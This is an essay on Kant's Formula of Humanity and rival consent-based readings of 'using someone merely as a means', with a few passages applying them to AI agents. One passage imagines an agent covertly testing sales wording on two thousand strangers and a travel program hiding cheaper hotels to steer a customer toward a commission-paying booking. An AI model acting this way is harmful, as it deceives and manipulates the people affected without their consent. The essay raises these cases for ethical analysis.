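# Treating People Merely as Means: Actual, Possible and Rational Consent, Shared Ends, and What Each Would Forbid AI Agents

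## What Kant prohibits and what counts as using a person

Immanuel Kant held that people may use one another, but never merely as means. People use one another all the time. As Samuel Kerstein points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*, waiters use customers to get tips, and customers use waiters to get a meal. Kant's idea has shaped codes for medical research and arguments about slavery, employment and punishment, but he wrote only a few sentences on what counts as using someone merely as a means. Philosophers have since tried to define it, mostly by asking about the consent of the person used. The same question now comes up for AI agents, which write to people, hire them and arrange their choices, often without asking them.

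### The command and its terms

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant gave several versions of what he took to be the supreme principle of morality. One of them, which philosophers call the Formula of Humanity, requires each of us to use humanity, in our own person and in everyone else's, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means".

Pauline Kleingeld's *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’* (2020) takes "humanity" here to mean the capacity to act on rational principles and to set ends independently of inclination, not the human species. Any being with that capacity has humanity in this sense. Paul Formosa remarks in *Dignity and Respect* that when Kant wrote of rational beings who are not human, he was thinking mainly of rational inhabitants of other planets. Scholars disagree about exactly which rational capacities matter, but the answer makes no difference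 for competent adults. Nobody can detach the capacity from the rest of a person, so to use it is to use the person. Kleingeld compares this to running one program on a computer, which is still using the computer.

An end is what someone acts for, and a means is whatever makes it possible to bring that about. Most ends are things we want to get or produce, but an "end in itself" is a being whose existence already has a worth that limits what anyone may do in pursuit of other ends. Kant argues partly by elimination that there are such beings. The things we desire have worth only because we desire them, and beings without reason have worth only as means. If all worth were conditional in this way, no command could bind everybody regardless of what they wanted. So if there is such a command, something must have unconditional worth, and Kant proposes rational nature. He adds that each of us already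 thinks of our own existence this way, on a ground that holds equally for every other rational being. He offers that last step as a postulate and leaves the reasons for later in the book. Kleingeld and Formosa both ask what the rule requires without first accepting Kant's argument for it.

A maxim is the general principle a person actually acts on, as opposed to the law the person ought to act on. Kant gives the example of a man whose maxim is to borrow money whenever he thinks he needs it, promising to repay it though he knows he never will. The word "maxim" does not appear in the Formula of Humanity, but Kant later restates the formula as a limit on every maxim. His readers disagree about how much weight this gives the agent's own reasoning.

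The negative half of the command prohibits treating people merely as means. Kant allowed no exceptions to it, so a surgeon may not take one unwilling person's organs even to save five others. The positive half requires us always to treat humanity also as an end. Kant applies both halves to four examples. A man who kills himself to escape misery and a man who borrows on a false promise both violate the negative half. Someone who neglects his talents and a comfortable person who never helps anybody do not violate it, but they fail to promote humanity as an end. Formosa accordingly splits the formula into a Mere Means Principle, from which he derives our strict duties, and an Ends in Themselves Principle, from which he derives the looser duties to develop and aid rational capacities.

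Allen Wood, who translated the *Groundwork*, holds that people make far too much of the prohibition on using humanity merely as a means, and that nobody can derive a concrete duty from it. Kleingeld answers that Kant's sorting of his four examples would then make no sense, since all four people fail to promote humanity as an end but only two use it merely as a means. This looks right as a point about the text.

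In *Treating Others as Means, but not Merely as Means*, Tatiana Patrone argues that without firm criteria for "merely", people can excuse wrongful policies by saying that they also respect humanity as an end. She finds this happening in debates over "saviour siblings", children conceived partly to donate tissue to a sick brother or sister. She reads Kant as never permitting the use of others as means at all. Kleingeld cites a counterexample from Kant's later *Metaphysics of Morals*, where an employer may make direct use of a servant as a means while their contract lasts. But Patrone's practical worry remains until someone supplies firm criteria for "merely".

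### The false promise

Most attempts to supply them start from what Kant says about the lying borrower, which takes him two sentences.

In the first, Kant writes that the borrower wants to use the lender merely as a means, "without the end also being contained in this other". That is, the lender does not have the borrower's end. Kleingeld puts great weight on this wording because it could mean simply that the lender has not actually agreed.

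Kant's next sentence says that the lender cannot contain the end of the action because he "cannot possibly agree to my way of behaving toward him", in the wording quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Wood translates the German verb, *einstimmen*, as "be in harmony with", which need not involve giving anyone permission, while Kleingeld translates it as "consent". On either translation, Kant does not say what makes agreement impossible. It might be impossible because the lender does not know what is going on and so has no chance to agree or refuse, or because he would have to be irrational to agree. Kant also does not say what the lender would be agreeing to, which could be the borrower's action, the borrower's maxim, or the particular use the borrower makes of him.

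The phrase "contain the end" is no clearer. The borrower may want the money for cancer research, and the lender may care about that too, so Kant presumably means the borrower's proximate, or direct, end, which is to get the money without paying it back. It is also unclear whether containing an end means wanting the same outcome. Formosa gives the example of a tennis final between Pete and Andre. Each wants to win, so neither can share the other's end, yet both have freely agreed to play. If agreeing and sharing an end are separate tests, they give opposite results here. Formosa doubts that Kant meant two tests, since Kant would surely have mentioned it. He suggests that both people must contain the end of doing the action together, as two chess players both want to play by the rules although each wants to win.

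Kant next turns to attacks on people's freedom and property, which he says fail to value others as beings able to contain in themselves "the end of precisely the same action". These examples show that deception is not essential to the wrong, because a robber need not deceive anyone. The quoted phrase also gives Formosa some support, although Formosa's repair depends heavily on how one describes the action, since the same game can be described as "playing chess" or "beating you at chess".

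Four readings have come out of these lines:

- On the actual consent reading, using someone is wrong unless the use is conditional on the person's having in fact agreed to it.
- On the possible consent reading, it is wrong if the person has no real opportunity to agree or refuse.
- On the shared-ends reading, it is wrong if the person cannot hold the end for which the agent uses him or her.
- On the rational consent reading, it is wrong if the person, informed and free to decide, would lack sufficient reason to agree.

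A bare "yes" does not settle much on any of these accounts. In Kant's false-promise example, the lender agrees to a loan without knowing that the borrower does not intend to repay it. Genuine consent is agreement that is informed, competent and free of deception, coercion and manipulation. For Kleingeld, this means the person must know which end they would serve, how the other person plans to pursue it, and what it will require of them. She leaves some details open, including whether consent must always be explicit and whether agreeing to a general policy covers each later application.

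### When one person uses another

None of these tests applies until one person uses another, and that is harder to define than it looks.

Benefiting from someone does not by itself count as using them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a runner who, on her usual route, enjoys the singing of a stranger who happens to walk by.

Kerstein at first proposed that an agent uses another person when the agent intentionally does something to that person to secure an end. This correctly implies that a passenger who boards a bus to cross town uses the driver. But it also implies that an usher at a concert uses a spectator by pushing them aside to reach a small child about to fall through a balcony railing. This is wrong, because the spectator was only in the way. Kerstein therefore added that the agent must also intend the other person's presence or participation to contribute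 to the end. The usher has no such intention, so the usher does not use the spectator.

A bomber pilot who attacks enemy combatants, foreseeing that bystanders will be harmed, does not use the bystanders either, because the attack would go just as well if they had all left town. He would be using them if he bombed them so that their deaths would frighten a government into surrender, because his plan would then depend on their presence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Treating Persons as Means* caution that a pilot who uses no bystander may still be acting wrongly.

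Kleingeld looks instead at the reasoning that leads someone to act. On her definition, you use another person as a means exactly when your own reasoning gives that person a part in achieving or furthering your ends. Kleingeld gives the example of a woman at a dark, muddy music festival who sits down on a man who has drunk himself into a coma, taking him to be a large bag. An onlooker might say that she is using him as a seat, but in her own reasoning she is using a bag, so by Kleingeld's definition she is not using the man as a means.

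The two definitions give the same results for the runner, the usher and the pilot. They might give different results for a runner who changes her route to hear the singer. On Kleingeld's definition she uses the singer, because he now has a role in her plan. On Kerstein's, whether she uses him depends on whether running past someone counts as doing something "to or with" him.

They differ on rescue. Under Kerstein's definition, a physician who treats a patient to save his life uses him, because she cannot treat him unless he is there. Derek Parfit, whose work is the main source of the rational consent reading, found this implausible. Kleingeld likewise denies that a passer-by uses a collapsed jogger by giving her cardiopulmonary resuscitation purely to help. In her view, the end is to save the jogger and the means is the resuscitation. Her own definition does not obviously support this result,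 because the rescuer's plan plainly involves the jogger's body. A rule attributed to Paulus Kaufmann in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes would support it. Under that rule, an agent does not use someone when the agent ultimately aims at some state of that very person, good or bad. The drawback is that the rule also implies that a torturer who acts from pure malice does not use his victim.

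Theft is harder to explain as using a person, because a thief who takes a bag from an unlocked car may never think about its owner, who therefore seems to serve no end in his reasoning. Kleingeld (2024), in *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means*, replies that on Kant's theory a person's property is so closely related to them that whoever uses it for his own purposes without their consent uses them. This fits Kant's remark about attacks on property, but it stretches the definition, since the person enters the thief's reasoning only through the thing he takes. It is unsettled which things are linked to a person closely enough for this to hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether using cells or social media data derived from a person counts as using that person. If so, the prohibition extends to biobanks and technology companies.

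### "Use" or "treat"

Kant's verb in the formula is *brauchen*, "to use", but many English readers know the formula as a ban on *treating* people merely as means. H. J. Paton and Lewis White Beck, two leading mid-twentieth-century Kant scholars, translated it that way. Kleingeld thinks they probably did so because "using" someone "as an end" sounds awkward, though Kant repeats that phrase in later works. Kant also writes "treat" (*behandeln*) at least once, which Kleingeld considers consistent because using is one way of treating.

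The choice between "treat" and "use" changes what the prohibition covers. One can treat people as mere things, by regarding them that way, without using them for anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Japa Pallikkathayil holds that one treats another merely as a means by violating her rights or by expressing a denial of her equal standing. On that account, a criminal who shoves someone aside while escaping treats that person merely as a means, and so does someone who ridicules another person. Neither uses the other person, so a prohibition on using people merely as means would not cover them. "Use" fits Kant's examples better, since the lying borrower does use the lender. Kleingeld blames the puzzle about the rescued jogger on the translation, but "use" helps less with it than she suggests, because on Kerstein's definition the rescuer uses the jogger too.

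Even if the prohibition is read narrowly, conduct that falls outside it can still be wrong. Someone who lets a stranger drown out of indifference uses nobody, but he violates the positive half of the formula. Contempt is also wrong, even when it involves no use. Kleingeld discusses a mine whose chemical runoff poisons a neighbour's well. If the owner deliberately dumped the chemicals on the neighbour's land because it was convenient, without asking her, he used her merely as a means. If he was careless, he did not use her, but he failed to respect her as an end. The harm is the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from the harm alone which wrong he committed.

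An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps on the instructions of a person or organisation, its principal. Its actions can affect its principal as well as third parties, who gave it no instructions. Suppose an agent told to improve a sales pitch emails two thousand strangers and, without telling them, uses their replies to find out which wording works. Another agent hires a courier through an app to collect a package, without saying what is inside or what the delivery is for. A third, a travel agent program, leaves the cheaper hotels off the list it shows a customer so that she will book one that pays the program's operator a commission.

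## Actual consent as the test

On the simplest version of the actual consent reading, anyone who uses a person without their consent uses them merely as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this condition in the work of Robert Nozick (1974) and T. M. Scanlon (2008). An AI agent that emails two thousand strangers and uses their replies to find out which sales pitch works would, on this reading, use them merely as means, because none of them agreed to take part in a test.

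The actual-consent test handles Kant's own examples easily. The lender in the false-promise case agreed to lend money, not to give it away, and nobody agrees to be robbed. The test also leaves the decision with the person whose body, time or money is at stake, so we do not have to work out whether he has good reasons for refusing.

But this condition covers only people who have not consented, and leaves open whether someone who has consented can still be used merely as a means. Kleingeld discusses a stronger version, which she calls the "bare actual consent" account, on which someone uses another person merely as a means if and only if the other has not actually consented to this use for this end.

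Some critics of the bare account object that people sometimes agree because of lies or manipulation. Kleingeld responds by counting only genuine consent, which she thinks solves the problem in principle, though perhaps not fully in practice. Other critics say the account forbids too much, including the rescue of an unconscious person, who cannot agree to it. Kleingeld adds that it also forbids too little, since someone may happen to agree to something monstrous.

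### Kleingeld's account

Her own account keeps actual consent but moves the test to the agent's reasoning. On Kleingeld's definition, a man uses a woman merely as a means in exactly those cases where:

1. he uses her as a means to some end of his,
2. he has not made this use depend on her consent "as a matter of moral principle",
3. and the consent that counts is her genuine, actual agreement to serve his end in this particular way.

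Making the use of a person conditional on their consent means being prepared not to go ahead if they refuse. The agent then has to find an acceptable alternative, put the project off or give it up. A manager who asks an employee to work on Sunday, but would have put her on the rota whatever she said, has not made the shift conditional on her consent, even if she says yes.

The words "as a matter of moral principle" add a requirement about why the agent accepts this limit. Kleingeld draws it from Kant's contrast between persons and things. An owner may use a thing as he likes, but whether he may use a person is not entirely up to him, because her freedom limits his. Kant writes that a rational being must serve in every maxim as the "limiting condition" of our optional ends. Kleingeld treats this condition as always applying to all of an agent's practical reasoning. She does not think each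 maxim needs a consent clause, since Kant's own examples of good maxims contain none.

On Kleingeld's account, asking people's permission only because it is convenient is not enough to avoid using them merely as means. Suppose the people who run a research clinic recruit only volunteers because unwilling participants would miss appointments, but would switch to unwilling participants if that became cheaper. On this account, they use the volunteers merely as means even though every volunteer has agreed.

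Kleingeld points out that we already apply this standard, harsh as it may sound, to informed consent in medical research. Even if her subjects happen to be willing, a researcher must follow procedures designed to ensure that they understand the study and join it voluntarily, and she may use only those who do.

The account is strongest on slavery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mother who cannot afford a good education for her children. A rich man offers to pay for excellent schools if she will serve as his personal slave, and she agrees. She understands the arrangement, and he has not threatened to make her worse off. It is hard to explain what is wrong here on the bare account. Kleingeld argues that anyone who takes on a slave, even a willing one, adopts the principle of using that person without needing further consent. If he used her only when she agreed, she would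 not be his slave. Likewise, a master who lets his slaves rest in the hottest part of the day still uses them merely as means, because he alone decides whether they rest, even though they want to.

In a 2024 reply to critics, Kleingeld tied this to Kant's political thought. Kant defines freedom as independence from compulsion by another's arbitrary choice, and contrasts it with slavery and domination. On her reading, the prohibition forbids claiming the power to use another person at one's own discretion. Kant did not apply this to everyone. Kleingeld notes that he defended race-based slavery around the time he wrote the *Groundwork*, and she thinks he gave up the underlying belief in a racial hierarchy only in the mid-1790s.

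### What the person has to agree to

On Kleingeld's account, the person has to agree to the use itself, not just to the agent's maxim. Suppose an employer's maxim is to offer fair terms to everyone he hires. A job applicant may endorse that maxim and still prefer a better-paid or more agreeable job elsewhere. The employer may not use her services unless she takes the job he offers.

The two parties must also share an understanding of what they are agreeing to. Kleingeld requires that the person know which end he would serve. Read strictly, a bus passenger would fail this requirement if she did not tell the driver why she was crossing town. The requirement is more plausible if it covers only her immediate end of getting across town.

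Under this test, having good reason to consent does not count as consenting. Kant thinks that we have a duty to help others, so a person may sometimes have a duty to consent. Kleingeld holds that if he refuses anyway, nobody may go ahead without his consent. In her example, tricking an egoist into contributing to a good cause uses him merely as a means, however good the cause is. She also argues that agreement given only out of desperation, as in a sweatshop, is not genuine.

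### The evidence in Kant

Kleingeld offers all this as an interpretation of Kant, and her case begins with the order of his two sentences on the false promise. Kant says first that the lender does not contain the borrower's end, and then that the lender "cannot possibly" agree. Kleingeld takes "cannot possibly" as an explanation, though many readers take it as the criterion. On her reading, the lender has not consented because the borrower is deceiving him about what he would be consenting to.

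Her plainest evidence comes from lectures on natural law that Kant gave while he was writing the *Groundwork*. According to the transcript, he said that when he makes a contract with a servant, the servant must also be an end and not merely a means, and he added, "He must also will it."

In the later *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant argues that hiring a servant requires a contract in which both sides declare their will, and that the servant keeps the right to end it. Likewise, if a lender has not genuinely agreed to a loan, the borrower has misappropriated the money. Kleingeld reads Kant as extending this requirement of consent to every case in which one person wants to use another's powers or property.

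This is good evidence that Kant had actual agreement in mind when he thought about hiring and borrowing. It is weaker evidence for a definition that covers every way of using a person, because we should expect consent to decide the matter in contracts whatever the right account of other cases is. Kleingeld observes that a person who cannot consent also does not consent, so the phrase "cannot possibly" fits her reading as well as its rivals. She asks defenders of the rival readings to explain why Kant stresses actual consent in so many places if he meant something else, which seems fair.

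*Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, however, argues that Kant thought people could agree to let others use them merely as means. Kant condemns servility, in which a person gives up his claim to count as more than a means to other people's ends. He also held that people who have sex outside marriage use each other merely as means, though both may have agreed to it. The argument does not depend on Kant being right about sex, because if he held this view, he cannot have thought that consent was enough to keep someone from being used merely as a means.

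Kleingeld's partial answer is that Kant also forbids us to use ourselves merely as means, so there are some requests that nobody should grant, and therefore nobody should make. For example, nobody should agree to be an accomplice in a deception, so nobody should ask another person to be one. But this shows only that the request is wrong, not that the person making it uses the other merely as a means. Two unmarried people who have sex, and who would each stop on principle if the other refused, seem to pass Kleingeld's test, yet Kant says that they use each other merely as means.

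The account therefore looks incomplete as an interpretation of everything Kant wrote. Someone who only wants a workable principle can drop Kant's sexual ethics without much regret. Servility is harder to set aside because, as *Consent and the Mere Means Principle* points out, servile people exist and may well consent to this kind of treatment.

### The willing victim

In Kleingeld's main case against the bare account, a genocidal dictator subjects several members of the ethnic group she is annihilating to dangerous medical experiments that are expected to benefit the rest of humanity. One of them happens to consent. He is a radical act-utilitarian, someone who judges each act by its total consequences, and he believes the benefits vastly outweigh his own agony. The dictator had assumed that nobody would agree, does not care either way, and laughs with contempt when she hears of his consent.

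On the bare account, the dictator uses all her victims merely as means except the man who consents. Kleingeld rightly finds this odd, because the dictator does the same thing to all of them for the same reason, and his consent has no influence on what she does. If the test is instead whether she made her use of people conditional on their consent, she fails it with every victim.

A defender of the bare account might reply that consent must play some part in the agent's choice. Kleingeld rules out this reply with a second version of the case, in which the dictator selects only people who consent, because she perversely finds it funny. Consent now determines who ends up in the laboratory, but she would select the people who protest most loudly if she felt like it.

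In a 2024 comment on Kleingeld's article, Claudia Blöser thought that the account still forbids too little. She imagines a dictator whose maxim is to experiment only on people who consent, and who is confident of finding enough act-utilitarians who will. Blöser holds that the dictator still uses these people merely as means, because a person can actually consent to being used that way.

Kleingeld replied that Blöser had left out the words "as a matter of moral principle". This dictator prefers willing subjects because they give her less trouble. Kleingeld adds that she would not be a genocidal dictator if she really valued human beings as ends in themselves.

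I take this reply to defeat Blöser's example.

Her general point is harder to answer. Suppose the dictator is instead a conscientious doctor who, on principle, would never experiment on anyone without their informed agreement. The act-utilitarian volunteers for an experiment that will probably kill him, and she accepts. Kleingeld's definition does not clearly imply that she uses him merely as a means.

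Kleingeld can say that the doctor acts wrongly even if he doesn't use the volunteer merely as a means. She holds that avoiding such use is necessary for acting permissibly but not sufficient, and that the other person's consent doesn't relieve anyone of responsibility for an immoral project. That may be right, but then the lack of consent doesn't explain why the doctor acts wrongly. She could also say that nobody who valued the volunteer as an end would accept his offer, so the doctor lacks the right principle after all. But then we would need to know what valuing someone as an end requires before we could apply the test.

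### The unconscious jogger

An unconscious jogger who has collapsed in a park cannot consent to cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), and she is carrying no record of her wishes. If using someone without consent always treats that person merely as a means, and if treating people that way is always wrong, then a passer-by who tries to save her life seems to act wrongly, which hardly anybody accepts.

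In 2020, Kleingeld answered that the passer-by does not use the jogger at all, so the question of consent never comes up.

Kleingeld reports that Melissa Seymour Fahmy, who defends a duty-based account, still believes that on Kleingeld's account even a well-meaning rescuer necessarily uses the jogger merely as a means. Fahmy seems to have the stronger argument, since Kleingeld herself cites Kant's view that using part of a person's body can count as using the person. The rescuer performs CPR by pressing on the jogger's chest, so we can't treat the CPR as a means separate from the jogger.

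The "not used" answer raises another problem. Kant's verb "use" governs both halves of the Formula of Humanity. *The Use of the Formula of Humanity* argues that if the prohibition applies only to people we use, so must the command to treat humanity as an end. The formula would then give us no positive duties to people we are not using, so if the passer-by does not use the jogger, it could not require him to help her.

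Kleingeld has since suggested that "using" is the right word for the prohibition, while the wider word "treating" may suit the attitude we owe to people as ends, since Kant's examples of that attitude don't involve using anyone. This fits the examples, but it requires reading one verb in two ways in the same sentence.

Irina Schumski, another critic, argued that Kleingeld should address the missing consent directly instead of focusing on use. Kleingeld kept her original answer but added one based on presumed consent. When someone suddenly collapses and needs CPR to survive, a rescuer may presume the person's consent. Evidence can overturn this presumption, such as a living will that refuses resuscitation. Kleingeld thinks presuming consent is morally better than alternatives such as rolling dice or letting people die unless there is clear proof that they want to live.

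Presumed consent covers the CPR and little else. It does not entitle a fame-seeking rescuer to post pictures of the unconscious jogger, and it does not excuse people who could have asked. Oliver Sensen describes a "quick thinker" who uses other people for his own interests in a way that happens to benefit them too. Kleingeld replies that the quick thinker should have asked, but allows that he could perhaps have presumed consent if there had been no time.

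This may no longer be an actual consent account, because the jogger has not actually consented to anything. She probably wants to live, but wanting something is not the same as agreeing to it, and Kant holds that a contract requires both sides to declare their will. Kleingeld also defends the presumption partly by arguing that it is the morally better assumption to make, which is not evidence about what the jogger has agreed to.

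Kleingeld's focus on the agent helps here. A rescuer who cannot ask the jogger can still make his conduct conditional on her will, because he can be ready to stop if he finds a living will in which she refuses treatment. The bare account does not allow for this. So Kleingeld can meet the objection, but only if she amends her definition so that a reasonable presumption of consent counts in place of actual consent when nobody can ask the person.

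### The emergency trial

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a harder medical case. A patient arrives at an emergency room unconscious and severely injured. The physician judges that only an experimental treatment could save him, so she uses him in a study of a new technique to prevent blood loss. The encyclopedia concludes that both the simple version and Kleingeld's account imply, implausibly, that she uses him merely as a means.

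Here the patient is being used, since he is a subject in a study, so Kleingeld separates the treatment from the research. The physician may presume that the patient consents to the treatment if it is the only way to save him, but she may not infer that he consents to taking part in the study. Researchers ordinarily ask the patient for consent as soon as they can, and exclude his data if he refuses.

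This works well for a patient who recovers, but less well for one who dies before anyone can ask him. If the researchers keep his data, they use him without his consent, and a presumption that he wanted to live does not obviously extend to a wish to contribute to science. If they must discard the data of everyone who dies, the study will make the treatment look safer than it is. Kleingeld could widen the presumption to cover such research, but she would then need an argument about what patients would want from medical research, and her argument about people who collapse in parks does not provide one.

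### Formosa's exceptions

Formosa builds exceptions into the test from the start. He thinks that we normally need a person's actual consent, or at least the absence of actual refusal. Someone who refuses to play chess has made it her end not to play, so she cannot also share the end of playing, and nothing rationally requires her to change her mind. He then lists three conditions under which actual consent does not settle the matter:

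- *Competency.* The person cannot give or refuse consent, for example because she is unconscious.
- *Rationally required.* The person rationally must share the end, so her refusal does not remove the agent's authority to act. Formosa's example is a police officer arresting a criminal.
- *Rationally forbidden.* The person cannot rationally share the end, so her agreement gives the agent no authority. Formosa's example is consent to slavery.

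These exceptions give plausible results for the jogger, the emergency patient and the mother who agrees to become a slave. But the competency exception needs a limit, or it would let people do whatever they liked to anyone unconscious. Formosa's rough limit is that the person could, would or must share the end if she could will any end at all. He leaves the details to a fuller account of how to decide for others.

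In the CPR case, he says that the unconscious woman rationally must consent, because she has a duty to herself to preserve her rational capacities and nothing else will save her. This permits the same rescue as Kleingeld's presumption but for a different reason, which matters if the rescuer finds a living will that refuses resuscitation. Kleingeld's presumption then fails, and the rescuer has to stop. If the rescuer's authority comes from the woman's duty to herself, it is not clear why a record of her wishes should remove it.

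Formosa accepts that a duty of this kind can override a refusal. In a case he takes from Parfit, a woman is about to end her life during a depression that will soon lift, and Formosa holds that a bystander may stop her against her will. He also holds that nobody may override a refusal merely to make the other person happier, and he suggests that the duty might not apply to someone whose rational agency a terminal illness has irreversibly destroyed. Still, on his account, what a person ought to will can override what she does will. This is consistent with his aim, which is to explain what Kant meant by possible consent. But anyone who uses his exceptions to defend the actual consent reading has partly given that reading up.

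### The stranger who blocks the light

A woman with a light shining in her eyes moves so that a stranger's body blocks it, without asking him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this case from a 1995 book by G. A. Cohen and argues that every actual consent account, including the one with Formosa's exceptions, implausibly implies that she uses the stranger merely as a means.

The replies that worked for the jogger do not work here. In the woman's own reasoning, the stranger serves as a screen, so she uses him on Kleingeld's definition. She cannot rely on presumed consent, because he is awake and she could easily ask. Formosa's exceptions do not apply either, since the stranger is competent and reason neither requires nor forbids him to keep the light off her.

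Perhaps he has tacitly agreed to this by standing in a public place. Kleingeld could give this answer, since she leaves open whether consent must always be explicit. But suppose he tells the woman that he does not want her to use him as a screen. On Kleingeld's account, the woman then has to move. Most people would think that she may stay, provided she is not bothering him in some other way. If they are right, she never needed his consent. The actual consent reading therefore needs some way to tell which uses of a person require consent, and the idea of consent alone cannot provide it.

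## Possible consent as the test

The possible consent reading requires only that a person have a real opportunity to agree or refuse, whichever she would have chosen. Onora O'Neill (1985) developed it in *Between Consenting Adults* by asking what it takes to avoid "using" people. Christine Korsgaard (1986) reached a similar view in *The Right to Lie* while trying to explain why Kant condemned every lie.

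### A refusal that makes a difference

O'Neill denies that using people means being cold towards them. A customer and a salesperson can deal with each other impersonally without wronging each other, and a seducer can use someone while being charming.

O'Neill also rejects actual consent as the test, because people can appear to consent without really consenting. We consent to a proposal as we understand it, and we may have missed the part that matters morally. Agreement can be spurious even when nobody has lied. *Consent and the Mere Means Principle* reports her point that, if Karl Marx was right, people sometimes agree to things out of false consciousness, a distorted picture of their own situation. She doesn't want to ask what a fully rational person would agree to either, since that could let us coerce people in the name of their more rational selves.

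She asks instead whether the person could have refused, and so stopped the agent or made him change what he does. Victims of deception can't do this because they don't know what there is to refuse, and victims of coercion can't because their refusal has no effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a repairer who tricks a customer into authorising expensive work on her refrigerator. The customer could have turned down the work, but she couldn't refuse to be deceived because she didn't know it was happening. Similarly, the strangers who answer an AI agent's sales email could have declined to reply, but they couldn't decline to take part in a test of its wording because they had never heard of the test.

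Japa Pallikkathayil thinks that merely possible consent is too weak a requirement. A murderer could ask whether he may shoot you and shoot you even though you say no, yet he would have given you an opportunity to refuse. Kahn (2014), in *Defending the possible consent interpretation from actual attacks*, replies that O'Neill never held anything so weak. O'Neill says that an agent who "presses on in the face of actively expressed dissent" leaves no genuine possibility of refusing. Kahn is right, so the murderer example is not an objection to O'Neill.

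But it is hard to say in general when a person can genuinely refuse. O'Neill doubts that any single list of conditions works everywhere. She suggests that in much prostitution two adults seem to strike a bargain, but pimps, brothel keepers and social ostracism may have left one of them unable to refuse. In such a case, the client may not be the one doing the coercing. Kahn asks whether past coercion stops undermining a person's present consent after a certain time, and he leaves the question open.

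Spurious consent is not a strong reason to prefer O'Neill's reading to the actual consent reading. Kleingeld deals with deceived and manipulated people by counting only genuine consent, and she would need much the same list of conditions as O'Neill. *Consent and the Mere Means Principle* points out that false consciousness also causes trouble for both readings. A woman taught all her life that she must obey her husband may have every outward opportunity to refuse him. If O'Neill replies that this opportunity is not genuine, we have to know what the woman would believe in better circumstances before we can apply the test.

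The two readings differ more over people who have said nothing at all, and Korsgaard's version shows how.

### Consent to the action

Korsgaard starts from Kant's remark that the lender "cannot possibly" agree to the false promise. She thinks this must mean more than that the lender would object. A thief might steal something its owner was about to give him. Both of them want him to have it, but he would still be using the owner merely as a means.

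Korsgaard argues that people cannot agree to an action if they lack knowledge or power. Her test is to suppose that the other person knew what you were trying to do and had the power to stop you. If that would make it impossible for you to do it, nobody can agree to it, and you are using the person merely as a means.

Suppose the lender sees through the false promise but is happy for the borrower to keep the money. If she tells him to forget the promise and take the cash, she is giving him a handout. If she keeps quiet and hands it over, she is only pretending to accept his promise. She does not accept a false promise in either case, because knowing that it is false changes what the transaction is. By contrast, an honest loan is still a loan when the lender knows everything about it.

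A mugging fails the possible consent test because the victim lacks the power to stop it, even though she knows exactly what the mugger wants. Korsgaard writes, "You cannot wrest from me what I freely give to you." If the victim could easily stop the mugger and gave him her wallet anyway, he would be receiving a gift.

This test gives a better result than actual consent for the woman who uses a stranger's body to keep the light out of her eyes. He has not agreed to anything and may not have noticed her, but her plan doesn't depend on his ignorance or helplessness. He would block the light just as well if he knew about it and could walk away, so she passes Korsgaard's test. It is less clear that she passes O'Neill's if he objects and she stays put. He can still walk off, but O'Neill might think she should have stopped when he said no.

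Korsgaard concludes from her view that any attempt to control people's reactions except by appealing to their reason treats them merely as means. A liar treats the other person's reason like a machine and works out which levers to pull. Korsgaard thinks we do something similar when we tidy up an anecdote, or stress one part of it, to be sure of getting the reaction we want. It is hard to believe that this is the same wrong as robbery, or that anyone could avoid it for long. She sees part of the difficulty. Every argument has to be presented somehow, and it may be impossible to put a case to someone who admires you without taking some advantage of the admiration.

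### Consent to the maxim

O'Neill and Thomas Hill, another Kantian philosopher, ask whether the other person can consent to the agent's maxim rather than to the action. The result is the same for Kant's own example, where the borrower's real maxim is to get money by making a promise he won't keep. He succeeds only if the lender thinks he is acting on some other maxim, so she can't agree to the real one. O'Neill allows that a maxim of coercion can be plain to its victim, as the mugger's is. But the mugger will take the wallet whether or not the victim hands it over, so she can't choose between agreeing and refusing.

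Korsgaard's and O'Neill's versions of the test differ when someone tells a lie in the course of doing something else. On Korsgaard's version, every lie fails because the person lied to cannot agree to it. O'Neill applies the test only to the agent's most fundamental maxims, since nobody could give other people a say over every intentional detail of what they do. A doctor whose basic principle is to treat patients honestly might therefore pass her test even if he once lies to a patient about being tired.

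### The organ donor and the drowning swimmer

Kleingeld argues that asking whether someone could consent to the action is too narrow a test, because it leaves out some violent ways of using people. Suppose a surgeon kills a healthy man and uses his organs to save five patients. An extreme altruist could agree to this, and the surgeon would still be doing the same thing. Since the nature of the action doesn't make consent impossible, it seems to follow that the surgeon doesn't use the man merely as a means, even if the man refuses. Kant can hardly have meant this, because he condemned even giving up a tooth to be put in someone else's mouth.

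According to *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, also by Kahn, Kleingeld misdescribes the action. On Korsgaard's account, the agent's maxim determines what kind of action he performs. A surgeon who operates only on volunteers acts on a different maxim from one who ignores refusals, so their actions are different. The man can agree to give up his organs but not to the surgeon taking them against his will.

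This covers the man who refuses and anyone the surgeon tricks or forces. But much now depends on how we describe the act. The man can consent to the surgeon "saving five people with this man's organs", but not to the surgeon "taking his organs without his consent". We can do the same with any use of a person. Nobody can consent to act as a light screen without his consent, so the woman with the light in her eyes would be acting wrongly after all, and the possible consent reading would become the actual consent reading.

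The obvious solution is to look at what the surgeon is prepared to do. If he would take the organs whatever the man said, his maxim leaves the man no way to refuse. This diagnosis seems right, but it is close to Kleingeld's own view that agents must make their use of people conditional on consent. It also counts against the woman again, if she would stay where she is whatever the stranger said.

Kleingeld thinks that consent to the maxim is too wide a test, because O'Neill applies it to everyone whom an action involves or affects. A man whose maxim is never to help anyone might let a swimmer drown when he could easily save her. The swimmer is crying out for help, so she can't agree to his maxim, and he would count as using her merely as a means. But he isn't using her for anything. He is like the comfortable person in Kant's examples, who never helps anybody but doesn't violate the prohibition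 on using people merely as means.

Kleingeld moves rather quickly here from what the swimmer wants to what she cannot agree to, the step Korsgaard warned against. But O'Neill's condition gives the same bad result without that step, because nothing the swimmer could refuse would stop the man from walking away.

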